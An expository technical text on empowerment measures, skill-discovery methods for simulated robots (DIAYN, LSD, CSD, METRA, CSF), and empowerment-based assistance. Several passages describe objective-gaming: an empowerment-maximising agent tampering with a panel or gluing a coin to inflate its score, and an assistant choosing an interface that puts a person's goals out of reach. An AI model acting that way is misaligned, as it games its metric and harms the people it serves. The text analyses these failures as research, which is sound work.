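The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm corrects for the duplicate left buttons in a single round. It starts with a probability of 1/4 for each button and gives each left button a score of 0.415 and the right button a score of 2. After reweighting, the right button has a probability of 1/2 and each left button has 1/6, which yields the full 1 bit. Other mixtures also give 1 bit, such as one where the agent makes all its left moves with one button and ignores the other two.

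The duplicate buttons don't change empowerment if the record leaves out which button the agent pressed. If the record includes the button, there are four possible outcomes and empowerment is 2 bits, as with the action log in the grid world.

An action also adds nothing to capacity if some mixture of the other actions would have the same outcome probabilities. For example, adding a third button that moves the marker left or right at random leaves the capacity of the two-button panel at 1 bit, but lowers the mutual information when all buttons are pressed equally often to 0.67 bits. A third button that leaves the marker where it is adds a new outcome, and raises both capacity and mutual information to 1.58 bits.

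If one of the three left buttons breaks and does nothing, the agent can press it to keep the marker still, which it couldn't do before, so capacity rises from 1 to 1.58 bits. An agent that maximises capacity and can tamper with the panel would therefore gain by breaking a spare button, unless it already had a way to keep the marker still.

### Capacity against on-policy mutual information

Pressing every button equally often is only one possible policy. On-policy mutual information depends on the policy, but capacity doesn't. As Belikov points out, training can therefore bring on-policy mutual information closer to capacity, or lead the agent to states with higher capacity, but it can't raise the capacity of a given state.

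One of the rewards he describes uses an inverse model, a network that predicts the action from the states before and after it. The reward for a press is log q(a|s′,s) − log π(a|s), where q is the probability the network gives to the actual action and π is the probability with which the agent chose it. Suppose the agent presses each of the panel's four buttons with equal probability. The three left buttons have the same effect, so after a left press even a perfect network gives each of them a probability of 1/3. The reward is then log₂(1/3) − log₂(1/4), or 0.415 bits, for a left press and 2 bits for a right press.

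These are the same numbers as the Blahut–Arimoto scores, and training on them has a similar effect. The agent presses the right button more often until it accounts for half of all presses, at which point every press has a reward of 1 bit. The agent is only compensating for the wiring, though an observer might conclude that it wants to move right. An imperfect network makes the average reward too low, so that average is a lower bound on the mutual information under the agent's policy, and therefore on capacity.

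Assuming a fixed habit, such as pressing all buttons equally often, can also reverse the ranking of two panels. Compare the panel with three left buttons and one right button with a panel that has one of each but moves the marker the wrong way on 2 per cent of presses. The first panel has the higher capacity, at 1 bit to 0.86. Uniform pressing achieves the second panel's full capacity but yields only 0.81 bits on the first, so the second ranks higher by mutual information under uniform pressing. An assistant that maximised this mutual information could improve the first panel's score by disconnecting two left buttons.

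Effective information, a measure developed by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues, is the mutual information between a system's states and their effects when an experimenter sets every state equally often. Its input distribution is therefore fixed by definition. If we treat the four buttons as four interventions, effective information is 0.81 bits. Merging the three left buttons into one intervention raises it to 1 bit. Noise can make the increase larger. Suppose a system has eight states. Each of the first seven leads at random to any of those seven, and the eighth always leads to itself. Effective information is 0.54 bits for the eight states, but 1 bit if we merge the first seven.

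Hoel calls such increases causal emergence and takes them as evidence that a coarse description can capture a system's causes better than a detailed one. But capacity stays at 1 bit in both examples, and merging can't raise it, because any mixture of merged actions was already available as a mixture of the original ones. The increase comes from the change in mixture, since choosing "left" and "right" equally often reduces each left button's share from 1/4 to 1/6. Hoel's *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017) describes the choice of scale as a way to get closer to a channel's capacity. On the panel, the increase shows that pressing the four buttons equally often was a poor way to use them, not that anyone gained control.

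### Longer sequences and what pruning discards

With k buttons and a horizon of n presses, there are kⁿ sequences. Ten presses give 1,024 sequences on the two-button panel and 1,048,576 on the four-button panel. On both panels the marker can end in only 11 places, because the order of the presses doesn't affect where it stops. Capacity is therefore log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, up from 1 bit with a single press. The duplicate buttons don't change the capacity, but they increase the number of sequences to check about a thousandfold.

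This growth is a large part of why so much of the literature relies on approximations. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) describe most work on maximising empowerment as simulated case studies with ad hoc approximations, and say that analytical results are scarce.

For worlds without noise, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* tries a random sample of the sequences, counts the distinct outcomes and takes the logarithm. The estimate can't exceed the true value, and it approaches it slowly if some outcomes are rare. If a random sequence leads to outcome s with probability p(s), then m samples should find about

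|S| − Σ (1 − p(s))ᵐ

of the |S| reachable outcomes. On the two-button panel, 100 random sequences of ten presses should find about 8.4 of the 11 places, for an estimate of 3.07 bits. With two extra left buttons, the same number of samples should find about 7.1 places, for an estimate of 2.83 bits. Only one sequence in 1,048,576 now takes the marker all the way to the right. True capacity is still 3.46 bits, so the copies have changed only the estimate, and enough extra samples would correct it.

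Impoverished empowerment chooses its sequences more deliberately. It keeps those that contribute most to the agent's empowerment and treats them as single actions from which to build longer sequences. On the two-button panel, it might work like this:

1. List the four sequences of two presses. Left-left moves the marker two places left, right-right moves it two places right, and left-right and right-left both return it to where it started.
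2. Drop right-left, because it duplicates left-right. The remaining three sequences still give log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.
3. Join the three sequences in pairs to make sequences of four presses. There are nine pairs instead of 16 full sequences, and they still reach all five possible places, which gives 2.32 bits.

Pruning doesn't change the value here, but a tighter limit on the number of sequences would. If the program kept only left-left and right-right, four presses could reach only three places, and the value would fall to 1.58 bits. Pruning can never make the value too high, because the remaining sequences were already available to the agent.

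A sequence that looks redundant may also matter later. Suppose pressing right-left-right-left opens a hatch. After two presses, right-left looks the same as left-right, so step 2 would discard it, and the program would never find the hatch. Recording the state of the lock as well as the marker's position would prevent this mistake. Extra detail can be useful during the search even if it isn't used in the final score.

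Pruning can also hide differences between states. If the program keeps eight sequences for each state, no state can score more than 3 bits, so a state with eight outcomes may tie with one that has 800. An agent that used the pruned values to choose between them would then have no reason to prefer the second.

### Seeing the coin before pressing

All the sequences so far were fixed in advance. To see what this leaves out, suppose the panel's two buttons now mean 0 and 1. A coin lands showing 0 or 1, the agent presses a button, and a lamp lights if the two numbers differ (the exclusive-or of coin and press). The record includes only the lamp.

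If the agent chooses a button before the coin lands, either button lights the lamp half the time, so the agent has no control over the lamp and the capacity is 0 bits. If the agent sees the coin first, it can choose between two rules. Pressing the number on the coin always leaves the lamp off, and pressing the other number always lights it, so the capacity from rule to lamp is 1 bit. With ten coins and ten lamps, the capacity is 0 bits in the first case and 10 bits in the second.

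Engineers call the first version open-loop and the second closed-loop. In the coin game, the difference in value between them is as large as the whole capacity. In their 2013 review, Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios while greatly increasing the computation. The computation does grow quickly. If each press can depend on all the coins so far, ten coins allow 2²⁰⁴⁶ different rules, compared with 1,024 fixed sequences.

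Shannon proved in his 1956 paper on zero-error capacity that feedback can't raise the ordinary capacity of a channel whose errors are independent from one use to the next. It does help in the coin game because the agent learns about the disturbance while it can still respond. Knowing the starting state can help in the same way. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* gives the example of an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions. The agent has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows where it is, and none if it has no idea where it is, because it can't predict what its sensor will read after any move.

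The choice between open-loop and closed-loop empowerment can reverse rankings. A lever that works 90 per cent of the time and otherwise does the opposite has a capacity of 0.53 bits. It ranks above the coin panel if the agent must press blindly, and below it if the agent can look first. The choice also changes the agent's incentives. An agent that computes open-loop empowerment would gain one bit by gluing the coin to the table, much as an agent might gain by locking up an unpredictable neighbour. With closed-loop empowerment, the agent gains nothing from the glue as long as it can see the coin.

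### Directed information

When actions can respond to events, ordinary mutual information can be positive even if the actions influence nothing. Suppose the panel is disconnected and the lamp shows the coin's value, but the agent presses whatever number the coin shows. The mutual information between the press and the record of coin and lamp is 1 bit, although the press affects neither.

Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, avoids this by following the order of events. For actions A and a trajectory of states S₀, S₁, …, S_T, it is

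I(A→S) = Σ I(A₁,…,A_t ; S_t | S₀,…,S_{t−1}),

summed over the steps t. Each term measures how much the actions up to that step help to predict the next state for an observer who already knows the earlier states. On the dead panel, the coin already predicts the lamp, so the press adds nothing and directed information is zero. Salge and colleagues' review credits Philippe Capdepuy with the suggestion, in 2010, that directed information could simplify the calculation of closed-loop empowerment.

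Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow feedback, record the whole path, and define empowerment as the largest directed information that any policy can produce. In the coin game, this value depends on what is recorded. If the record includes both the coin and the lamp, an agent that presses at random without looking already scores 1 bit, because an observer who knows the coin can work out the press from the lamp. The value is correct for that record, but it doesn't show whether the agent can choose the lamp's state.

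On-policy values can also mislead in the other direction. Someone who always wants the lamp on can look at each coin, press the other number and succeed every time. The lamp never varies, so on-policy mutual information is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that, once the goal is known, a person who pursues it by a deterministic rule generates no directed information. They call maximising directed information and pursuing a goal "opposite activities", since the first requires random variation in behaviour.

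### Process empowerment

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, chose a different formula for the closed-loop case. They maximise

I(S_{T+1} ; S₁,…,S_T, A₀,…,A_T | s₀)

over all policies that can respond to past states and actions. This is the mutual information between the final state and everything that happened on the way there, including the intermediate states as well as the actions. Without noise, the actions determine the intermediate states, so the value equals open-loop empowerment.

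Tiomkin and colleagues' algorithm extends Blahut–Arimoto by alternating between two calculations. It first uses the current policies to calculate the probability of each history given each final state. It then updates the policy for every step, favouring actions after which the rest of the history is informative about the final state and the final state is informative about the history so far. The algorithm can compute the policies for different steps in parallel, but the number of histories still grows exponentially with the horizon. The maximum value is unique, but the policies that achieve it aren't, although the paper calls the solution unique. For example, an agent with three identical left buttons can divide its presses among them in any way.

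Because the formula includes the intermediate states, it can credit an agent with events the agent didn't cause. The table compares three measures of the coin game, in bits, using illustrative calculations.

| Measure | Working panel, press fixed in advance | Working panel, press can respond to the coin | Dead panel, lamp shows the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, only the lamp recorded | 0 | 1 | 0 |
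| Directed information, coin and lamp recorded | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Process empowerment formula | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the dead panel, the agent sees the coin and the coin predicts the lamp, so the formula yields 1 bit even though no button works. A television that picks one of 1,000 images at random and keeps it on the screen would give an agent without a remote control a score of 9.97 bits. An optimiser of process empowerment could therefore favour random events with lasting effects, whether or not it can influence them.

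Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of noise. A purer version would keep the feedback but count only the effect of the actions. They didn't use that version because they had no equally convenient algorithm for it.

In the main experiment, a robot starts at one end of a narrow bridge, three cells long, with water on both sides and a large open area at the other end. At each step, with a probability of 0.3, wind pushes the robot to a random neighbouring cell instead of the one it chose. Open-loop empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge because many fixed action sequences end in the water. A robot that moves towards higher open-loop empowerment therefore stays where it started. Process empowerment rises steadily along the bridge, so the robot has a reason to cross. Without wind, the two measures have the same average over all cells. Both averages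 fall as the wind gets stronger, but the open-loop average falls faster.

A second test used a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. A fixed controller always steered the agent right, which, without noise, led it into the obstacle from a third of the starting rows. Tiomkin and colleagues mixed in actions that increased the agent's empowerment. With a horizon of three and no noise, both open-loop and process empowerment guided the agent around the obstacle. When random movements replaced at least 20 per cent of its moves, only process empowerment did. In a third test, the controller sometimes steered the agent off a circular racetrack. At 25 per cent noise, open-loop empowerment almost completely failed to compensate, while process empowerment still worked well.

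These results suggest that a map with feedback is a better guide where the agent has to correct its course, but they don't show how much of the advantage comes from the feedback. Some of the extra value on the bridge may come from the wind itself. A robot with no working motor would score above zero if a gust might blow it into the water early on, because its later position would depend on that gust. A useful comparison would keep the intermediate states in the formula but restrict the robot to fixed sequences. The experiments don't include this comparison, and they show maps and sample paths without success rates.

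### Which changes matter

Unless noted, each row of the table starts from the panel with one left and one right button. On-policy values assume the agent presses all buttons equally often, except where a row describes another habit. For the coin, on-policy values measure the information between the agent's rule and the lamp. Renaming the buttons changes neither value. The renaming is harmless for a program that relearns the buttons, but not for a person who knows the old layout, as the case of the assistant will show.

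| Change | Capacity, in bits | On-policy mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the buttons and keep the same habits | 1, unchanged | 1, unchanged |
| Add two left buttons and divide the old left presses among all three | 1, unchanged | 1, unchanged |
| Add two left buttons and press all four equally often | 1, unchanged | falls from 1 to 0.81 |
| Add a button that moves the marker at random | 1, unchanged | falls from 1 to 0.67 |
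| Press only the right button from now on | 1, unchanged | falls from 1 to 0 |
| Add a button that keeps the marker still, but never press it | rises from 1 to 1.58 | 1, unchanged |
| Add the same button and press all three equally often | rises from 1 to 1.58 | rises from 1 to 1.58 |
| Allow ten presses instead of one | rises from 1 to 3.46 | rises from 1 to 2.71 |
| Build sequences of four presses from left-left and right-right only | falls from 2.32 to 1.58 | falls from 2.03 to 1.50 |
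| Let the press respond to the coin | rises from 0 to 1 | rises from 0 to 1 if the agent wants the lamp on half the time, stays at 0 if it always wants the same result |

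## Simulated robots that learn skills by being distinguishable

On the control panel, an inverse model predicted which button the agent had pressed, and the agent received more reward when the button was easy to predict. Skill discovery applies the same idea to whole behaviours. A designer gives a simulated robot a set of meaningless labels, and the robot learns a different behaviour, or skill, for each one. The robot has no task, but it receives a reward when a second network, the discriminator, can identify the label from the states the robot visits. Designers hope that some of these skills will later help with tasks nobody specified in advance.

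Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a label z from a fixed distribution, usually one that makes all N labels equally likely.
2. Let the robot act for a whole episode under a policy π(a|s,z), which chooses actions from the current state and the label.
3. Train the discriminator q(z|s) to guess the label from the states the robot visited.
4. Reward the policy with log₂ q(z|s) − log₂ p(z) and update it by reinforcement learning.

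With four labels, a state that reveals the label with certainty earns 2 bits, and one that leaves all four equally likely to the discriminator earns 0. As with the inverse model, the discriminator's errors can only lower the average reward, so that average is a lower bound on the mutual information I(Z;S) between label and state. DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need"), a widely used version from 2019, scores every state the robot visits. An earlier version, VIC, scores only the final state, given the first.

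Treating each label as an input and the final state as the output gives a channel like the one used in closed-loop empowerment, because each label stands for a rule that can respond to events. Computing empowerment means finding the best mixture of a given set of rules, whereas skill discovery fixes the mixture and searches for the rules. The number of labels, N, is also fixed, so the score cannot exceed log₂ N bits, however much the robot could do. In the four-room house, two labels can yield at most 1 bit, although the agent's empowerment is 2 bits.

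Labels can also be continuous, such as points on a plane. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) analyse the case where the labels follow a standard normal distribution and the discriminator's guess has a fixed spread of 1. The lower bound then cannot exceed 0.72 bits per dimension, or 1.44 bits for the two-dimensional labels in most of their experiments.

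### Four skills in a hundred cells

*CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example to show how little a robot needs to do to get the maximum score. An agent on a 10 by 10 grid has four labels. If it moves to a different neighbouring cell for each label, the final cell identifies the label and the agent scores the full 2 bits, though it has explored only four of the hundred cells. It would also score 2 bits if it went to a different corner of the grid for each label.

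More labels would force the agent to spread out. With 100 labels, the maximum is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the agent can reach it only by assigning a different cell to each label. Laskin and colleagues consider this a potential problem too, because the agent would just memorise the grid.

In a robot with continuous joints, adding labels helps much less, because many distinguishable states lie close to the starting position. The simulated Ant, a standard four-legged test robot, has eight leg joints. Even with only two distinguishable angles per joint, it would have 256 possible poses. If it could hold all of them, it could use a different pose for each of 256 labels without taking a step.

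### Robots that strike poses

Experiments with the Ant show that robots do learn skills that differ only in such ways. Park and colleagues trained it with two-dimensional labels and compared their method, LSD, with six earlier ones, including DIAYN and DADS, which learns to predict the next state from the label. They measured coverage by counting how many one-unit-wide squares of ground the robot entered in 200 episodes, averaged over eight training runs. Without hints about which coordinates to vary, the robots trained with DIAYN and DADS learned to hold different postures and hardly travelled.

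Park and colleagues also measured the average distance between the first and last states of an episode, with every coordinate scaled to a comparable range. For the Ant and for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, robots trained with DIAYN or DADS ended closer to their starting state, on average, than robots that acted at random.

A designer can discourage posing by showing the discriminator only the robot's position on the ground. This coarser record can't raise the maximum score, but it means that holding different poses is no longer an easy way to score well. Robots trained this way with DIAYN and DADS learned to travel. However, the designer has to know in advance that travel matters, and the score no longer rewards skills that don't involve it.

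Laskin and colleagues saw the same frozen poses when they trained DIAYN on two other simulated robots, a two-legged walker and a four-legged quadruped. To test how useful the skills were, they let each robot, including an arm, practise without a task for 2 million steps and then gave it 100,000 steps to learn a task with a reward. The table shows scores for five of the twelve tasks, averaged over ten runs. The first column is for DDPG, the underlying learning algorithm, without the earlier practice.

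| Task | No earlier practice | DIAYN | CIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 748 | 498 | 885 |
| Walker, run | 325 | 158 | 486 |
| Arm, reach top left | 116 | 19 | 153 |
| Quadruped, stand | 392 | 851 | 761 |
| Quadruped, jump | 236 | 660 | 595 |

Practice with DIAYN made the walker and the arm worse at every task, but it more than doubled the quadruped's score on all four of its tasks. On standing and jumping, DIAYN beat CIC, the method that Laskin and colleagues proposed. Static skills can therefore be useful. Learning to hold a pose may help a quadruped that first has to get to its feet.

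The choice of simulator can hide the problem. In one version of a one-legged hopping robot, the episode ends when the robot loses its balance, and in another it always lasts 1,000 steps. DIAYN did fairly well in the first version but scored close to zero in the second. An agent that received one point for every step, whatever it did, scored higher than DIAYN in the first version and also failed in the second. Laskin and colleagues conclude that ending the episode early gave the robot a hint about the task, because it continued to receive rewards only while it stayed upright.

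### Why a lean and a long walk score the same

Suppose a robot with four labels can either walk 10 metres north, south, east or west, or lean 1 centimetre in the same four directions. If its sensor is exact, both sets of behaviours reveal the label and score 2 bits. Multiplying every recorded position by 1,000 turns the second set into the first, and rescaling doesn't change mutual information. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) states that I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z) for any invertible function f. Such a function can stretch distances or scramble the map, as long as no two places end up at the same point.

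The invariance applies to changes in how the same events are recorded. Mutual information can still fall if the robot moves less while its sensor noise stays the same. With Gaussian noise of 10 centimetres in each direction, the long walks would still score almost exactly 2 bits, but the leans would score only about 0.007 bits. The pendulum results depended on resolution in the same way. But simulated robots usually have precise sensors, and a few labels require only a few distinguishable outcomes, so tiny differences are enough to reach the maximum score.

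The score of 2 bits is correct here, because the discriminator can tell the four behaviours apart, and a better estimate would not lower it. The problem is that solutions can get the same score despite differences that matter a great deal to the designer. This differs from inflation, where the dial in the lift and the log of every action added bits, and an agent that maximised empowerment would seek them out. It resembles saturation, except that the tie is between behaviours instead of starting states.

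When many solutions score equally well, the training process determines which one the network learns. A policy network that starts out almost motionless can find small differences in posture long before it learns to walk, and once those differences reveal the label, further changes can't improve its score. Movement can also make the label harder to recover, because small random errors build up over a long run. In practice this gives static behaviours a slight advantage, which is how the 2022 study explains the drop below random movement.

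The easiest solution isn't always static. Park and colleagues also used a point that moves on an empty plane, with no joints to pose, in episodes of only ten steps. In one variant of DIAYN, the policy couldn't see its own position, so it had to choose its direction from the label alone. It learned to travel and later reached every goal within 10 units of the start along each axis. Steady travel was probably just the simplest way to make the labels distinguishable, not a sign that mutual information had become a better objective.

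### Adding a distance

LSD breaks the tie by rewarding distance as well as distinguishability. Park and colleagues derived it from the score used in VIC. A network φ turns each state into a short list of numbers, and the discriminator guesses the label from the change in φ over the episode, Δφ = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀). With a guess of fixed spread, the score to maximise is

−½ E‖z − Δφ‖² = E[Δφ·z] − ½ E‖Δφ‖² + a constant.

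The first term on the right is high when the change points in the direction of the label. The second penalises long changes, so the robot has no reason to make Δφ longer than the label requires. LSD drops the second term. That alone would let the network raise the reward by multiplying φ by a million while the robot stood still, so LSD also requires

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

for every pair of states. Two states can't be further apart in φ than they are in the record. With labels of length 1 and positions in metres, the leaning robot can now earn at most 0.01 and the walking robot up to 10.

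Rewarding distance alone doesn't guarantee different skills. With the usual code for four discrete labels, a 1 in one position and 0s in the others, the robot could go to the same distant spot for every label and still earn a quarter of the distance on average. LSD instead uses a 1 and three entries of −1/3, so the four codes average to zero, and the gains and losses cancel if every label leads to the same place. Changes the robot doesn't control, such as random images on a television, also cancel because they don't depend on the label.

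On the Ant and on Humanoid, a simulated person, LSD covered more ground than all six earlier methods, including the variants designed to focus on position. Removing any one of its three parts (the product with the label, the change in φ or the limit on φ) cut the Ant's coverage drastically. The table shows how often an agent in the world with the moving point reached a goal within 100 steps without further training. The goals lay within the stated distance of the start along each axis.

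| Method | 10 units | 20 units | 40 units | 80 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| DIAYN, policy can't see its position | 100% | 80% | 35% | 15% |
| DIAYN, trained from random starts | 41% | 20% | 12% | 5% |

Part of LSD's lead comes from how it selects labels. At every step, it points the label from the current state towards the goal, which works far beyond the area it trained in. DIAYN has to predict a label for a place it never visited in training. The table therefore measures how well each method reaches distant goals, and is weaker evidence on whether the training objective made the robots static.

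CIC also uses a distance, though less explicitly. It writes I(S;Z) as H(S) − H(S|Z), where H(S) is the variety of states, while DIAYN uses H(Z) − H(Z|S). The two expressions are equal, and Laskin and colleagues acknowledge that either one can end with the four neighbouring cells. But in their program, a network turns each change of state into a list of numbers, and variety is estimated from the logarithm of the distance between each list and its nearest neighbours. Increasing these distances raises the reward even when the discriminator could already tell the changes apart.

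### Which distance?

LSD's distance treats all coordinates alike, so it has the same problem with units as the pendulum's angle and speed. Park and colleagues made the coordinates comparable by dividing each one by its spread in 10,000 episodes of random movement. The continuous version of LSD then learned mainly to travel, because position on open ground can change far more than the angle of a joint. The robot's legs had to swing back and forth to move it, so they added almost nothing to the distance between its starting and final states.

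This distance can be large even when a robot arm at a table never touches a nearby object. The gripper and the object have the same kind of coordinates, so waving the gripper is enough. In the 2022 tests, LSD moved objects in many directions, but only because Park and colleagues had restricted the record to the object. In the 2023 study, LSD had the full record and did not learn to move the object, and neither did DIAYN or DADS.

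Their alternative, CSD, counts a change as large if it is rare under the robot's current behaviour. It trains a model that predicts the next state s′ from the current state s, with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and replaces ordinary distance by

d(s,s′) = (s′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s′ − μ).

If the standard deviation is 5 centimetres for the gripper's movements and 0.5 centimetres for the object's, a 5-centimetre shift counts as 1 for the gripper and 100 for the object (ignoring any correlation between the two). Once the robot learns to push the object, such shifts become common and count for less, so the robot gains more by moving on to something harder.

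Park and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with 13 possible tasks, such as opening the microwave or lifting the kettle. Each method used 16 labels and practised for 40,000 episodes without being given a task. They then ran 50 episodes with random labels and counted a task as achieved if the robot completed it at least once.

| Method | What it rewards | Kitchen tasks achieved, out of 13 |
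|---|---|---|
| DADS | Distinguishable changes of state | 0 |
| LSD | Ordinary distance | 2 |
| DIAYN | Distinguishable states | 4 |
| CSD | Rarity under current behaviour | 10 |

LSD completed fewer tasks than DIAYN, so adding an unsuitable distance can be worse than adding none. With CSD, the robot first learned to slide a cabinet door, and the measured distance for that movement fell as the robot learned to handle other objects. CSD also covered the most ground with the Ant and HalfCheetah. But it can miss slow, careful movements because it still rewards large changes.

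### Distance measured in steps

For *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) wanted a distance that would also work when the robot sees only camera images. Comparing pixels doesn't help, because a change in lighting can alter an image more than a walk across the room. They chose temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. It stays the same when the units change or when images replace coordinates, as long as the images still identify the state.

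METRA uses the same reward as LSD, but lets φ change by at most 1 between states that are one step apart. States 100 steps apart can then be at most 100 units apart in φ. In theory, this replaces mutual information with a Wasserstein dependency measure. This measures how far probability would have to move to turn the distribution that pairs each state with the label that produced it into one that pairs states and labels at random.

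Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots, usually with eight training runs for each result. METRA was the only method that learned to travel in different directions with a quadruped and a humanoid that saw only 64-by-64-pixel images. A coloured floor let the robots work out their position. LSD had worked well with coordinates but failed with images, and DIAYN and CIC also failed to explore. METRA covered the most ground in most of the tests.

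The choice of distance determines which behaviours the robot prioritises when it has room to learn only a few, as Park and colleagues point out. The 2023 study of CSD had already shown that the method accepts any non-negative function as its distance. The illustrative table below compares four pairs of opposite movements, each of which lets a discriminator identify one of two labels. Its third column divides each change by its usual size and squares the result, in the manner of CSD.

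| One of the two movements | Mutual information | Ordinary distance | Rarity | Temporal distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an arm that usually moves 50 cm by 50 cm | 1 bit | 0.5 m | 1 | 5 steps |
| Roll 3 m, where 1.5 m is usual | 1 bit | 3 m | 4 | 10 steps |
| Push a cup 5 cm, where 0.5 cm is usual | 1 bit | 0.05 m | 100 | 8 steps |
| Crank a hatch open by 20 cm, where 10 cm is usual | 1 bit | 0.2 m | 4 | 60 steps |

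All four options have the same mutual information. A robot that maximised ordinary distance would roll, one that maximised rarity would push the cup, and one that maximised temporal distance would crank the hatch. None of these choices follows from wanting distinguishable skills. If the designer cares about the cup because someone wants a drink, maximising rarity leads to the right choice by luck.

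Temporal distance also gives little weight to changes that are quick to make and impossible to undo. A robot might break a vase in one step and never be able to repair it. METRA's φ gives the same distance in both directions, so that distance can't exceed the shorter of the two temporal distances, which here is one step. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their distance may be too restrictive in worlds where many changes can't be reversed, and suggest a version that treats the two directions differently.

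### The mutual-information reply

METRA's success seemed to count against mutual information as an objective. In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that METRA is closer to older mutual information skill learning (MISL) methods than its description suggests. They analyze how METRA trains the network φ and how it trains the policy separately.

In theory, METRA limits the change in φ between every pair of neighbouring states, but the program uses a single multiplier for all pairs, so it limits only the average squared change. Zheng and colleagues trained METRA on the Ant for 20 million steps and found that this average was 0.9884, close to the predicted value of 1, with individual values spread around it. A single step can therefore change φ by more than one unit, which makes the link to temporal distance looser than the theory requires.

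With the limit in this form, METRA's objective for φ nearly matches a standard lower bound on the mutual information between labels and changes of state. Writing δ for φ(s′) − φ(s), the change over one step, the bound is

E[δ·z] − E[log E e^(δ·z′)],

where z′ is a randomly drawn label. It's a close relative of InfoNCE, the loss that EELMA uses for text games. When δ is short, the logarithm is roughly ‖δ‖²/2d for labels with d dimensions, which has the same form as METRA's penalty. Zheng and colleagues replaced METRA's objective for φ with this bound and got the same coverage on the Ant, without any appeal to Wasserstein distance.

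METRA rewards the policy with only the first term, δ·z. The omitted second term makes long changes less valuable. For two-dimensional labels of length 1 and a change that points along the label, lengthening δ from 1 to 10 raises the first term from 1 to 10, but raises the whole bound only from 0.76 to 2.06 nats. Omitting the second term therefore rewards large changes much more strongly. Zheng and colleagues interpret the remaining reward as a lower bound on one mutual information minus another, known as an information bottleneck.

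They built a method, CSF, from the contrastive bound for φ and the shortened reward for the policy. Over six tasks and ten training runs each, it performed about as well as METRA, with some results better and some worse. When they restored the missing term, so that the policy maximised the mutual-information bound alone, CSF failed to discover skills on the Ant. Their reply shows that a method can work without Wasserstein distance, but also supports the original criticism that mutual information alone doesn't make a robot explore enough.

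The form of the score also matters. CSF compares the label with the difference δ between two consecutive states, so a robot that holds a pose has δ = 0 and scores zero, however distinctive the pose is. This design choice rules out static skills, even though CSF's objective has no explicit distance. When Zheng and colleagues instead used a general network to compare the two states with the label, performance collapsed, as it did with two other formulas. They leave open whether CSF would work in worlds with many objects, random events or limited views.

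## An assistant choosing an interface: control over things nobody wants

An assistant may not know the goals of the person it works for. Several researchers have proposed that it should raise the person's empowerment instead of guessing, in the hope that more control will help the person reach whatever goals they have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. In their example, a robot that maximises a person's empowerment chooses an interface that puts all of the person's goals out of reach.

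The person stands in a hall with N rooms leading off it, and each room is a possible goal. There is also a board of m on-off switches that nobody cares about. At each of T steps, the person can press the button for one of the rooms, flip one switch or wait. The robot activates either the room buttons or the switches, and the other set does nothing. An active room button takes the person to its room, which has no exit.

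### Counting the paths

Nothing in this world is random, so capacity is the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat each whole path as an outcome.

When the board is active, the person can do m + 1 distinguishable things at each step: flip one of the m switches, or leave them all alone. Comparing each state with the one before it shows which switch the person flipped, so every sequence of these choices gives a different path. There are (m + 1)ᵀ paths, and the capacity is

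T log₂(m + 1).

When the room buttons are active, the person can enter any of the N rooms at any of the T steps, or never enter one. That makes NT + 1 paths, and the capacity is

log₂(NT + 1).

With four rooms, seven switches and three steps, the board allows 8³ = 512 paths and scores 9 bits. The room buttons allow 13 paths and score 3.70 bits. Even this lower score partly reflects when the person enters the room, which they may not care about. Counting only the choice of room gives 2 bits.

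The gap has no upper limit. Each extra switch raises the board's score and leaves the room buttons' score unchanged. Each extra step multiplies the board's paths by eight but adds only four paths for the room buttons, so the board's score grows in proportion to T and the room buttons' score grows only with the logarithm of T. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the board always scores higher if it has at least one more switch than there are rooms. Fewer switches are often enough. With four rooms and three steps, a board with two switches scores 4.75 bits.

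Some of this depends on recording the path, as the illustrative calculations below show for four rooms.

| Switches and steps | Board, path recorded | Rooms, path recorded | Board, final state only | Rooms, final state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 switches, 3 steps | 9 bits | 3.70 bits | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 100 switches, 3 steps | 19.97 bits | 3.70 bits | 17.35 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 7 switches, 30 steps | 90 bits | 6.92 bits | 7 bits | 2.32 bits |
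| 1 switch, 5 steps | 5 bits | 4.39 bits | 1 bit | 2.32 bits |

If only the final state counts, as in Klyubin and colleagues' original definition, adding steps eventually stops raising the board's empowerment, because seven switches have only 128 settings. A board with one switch then has less empowerment than the four rooms, but the board's lead still grows without limit as switches are added. The lack of exits also lowers the room buttons' empowerment. If the person could move from room to room, the buttons would allow 85 three-step paths, or 6.41 bits, which is still less than the board's 9.

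The example exaggerates a common situation. People's goals are few and coarse compared with everything that can vary around them. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, we care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. A robot with fine control over dust could give a person many bits of influence that serve none of their goals.

The preprint discloses that the language model Claude did the mathematical derivations, drafted the text and wrote the code. One of the researchers directed this work and revised the prose, and they used further instances of Claude and Google's Gemini to look for mistakes. The two capacities are easy to check by hand because doing so only requires counting paths.

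### Goal revelation

Goal revelation is the mutual information between the goal G that a person pursues and the path ξ that results:

I(G;ξ) = H(G) − H(G|ξ).

It measures how much an observer who sees the path but not the buttons would learn about the goal. If the observer initially considers all N goals equally likely, this amount can't exceed log₂ N bits.

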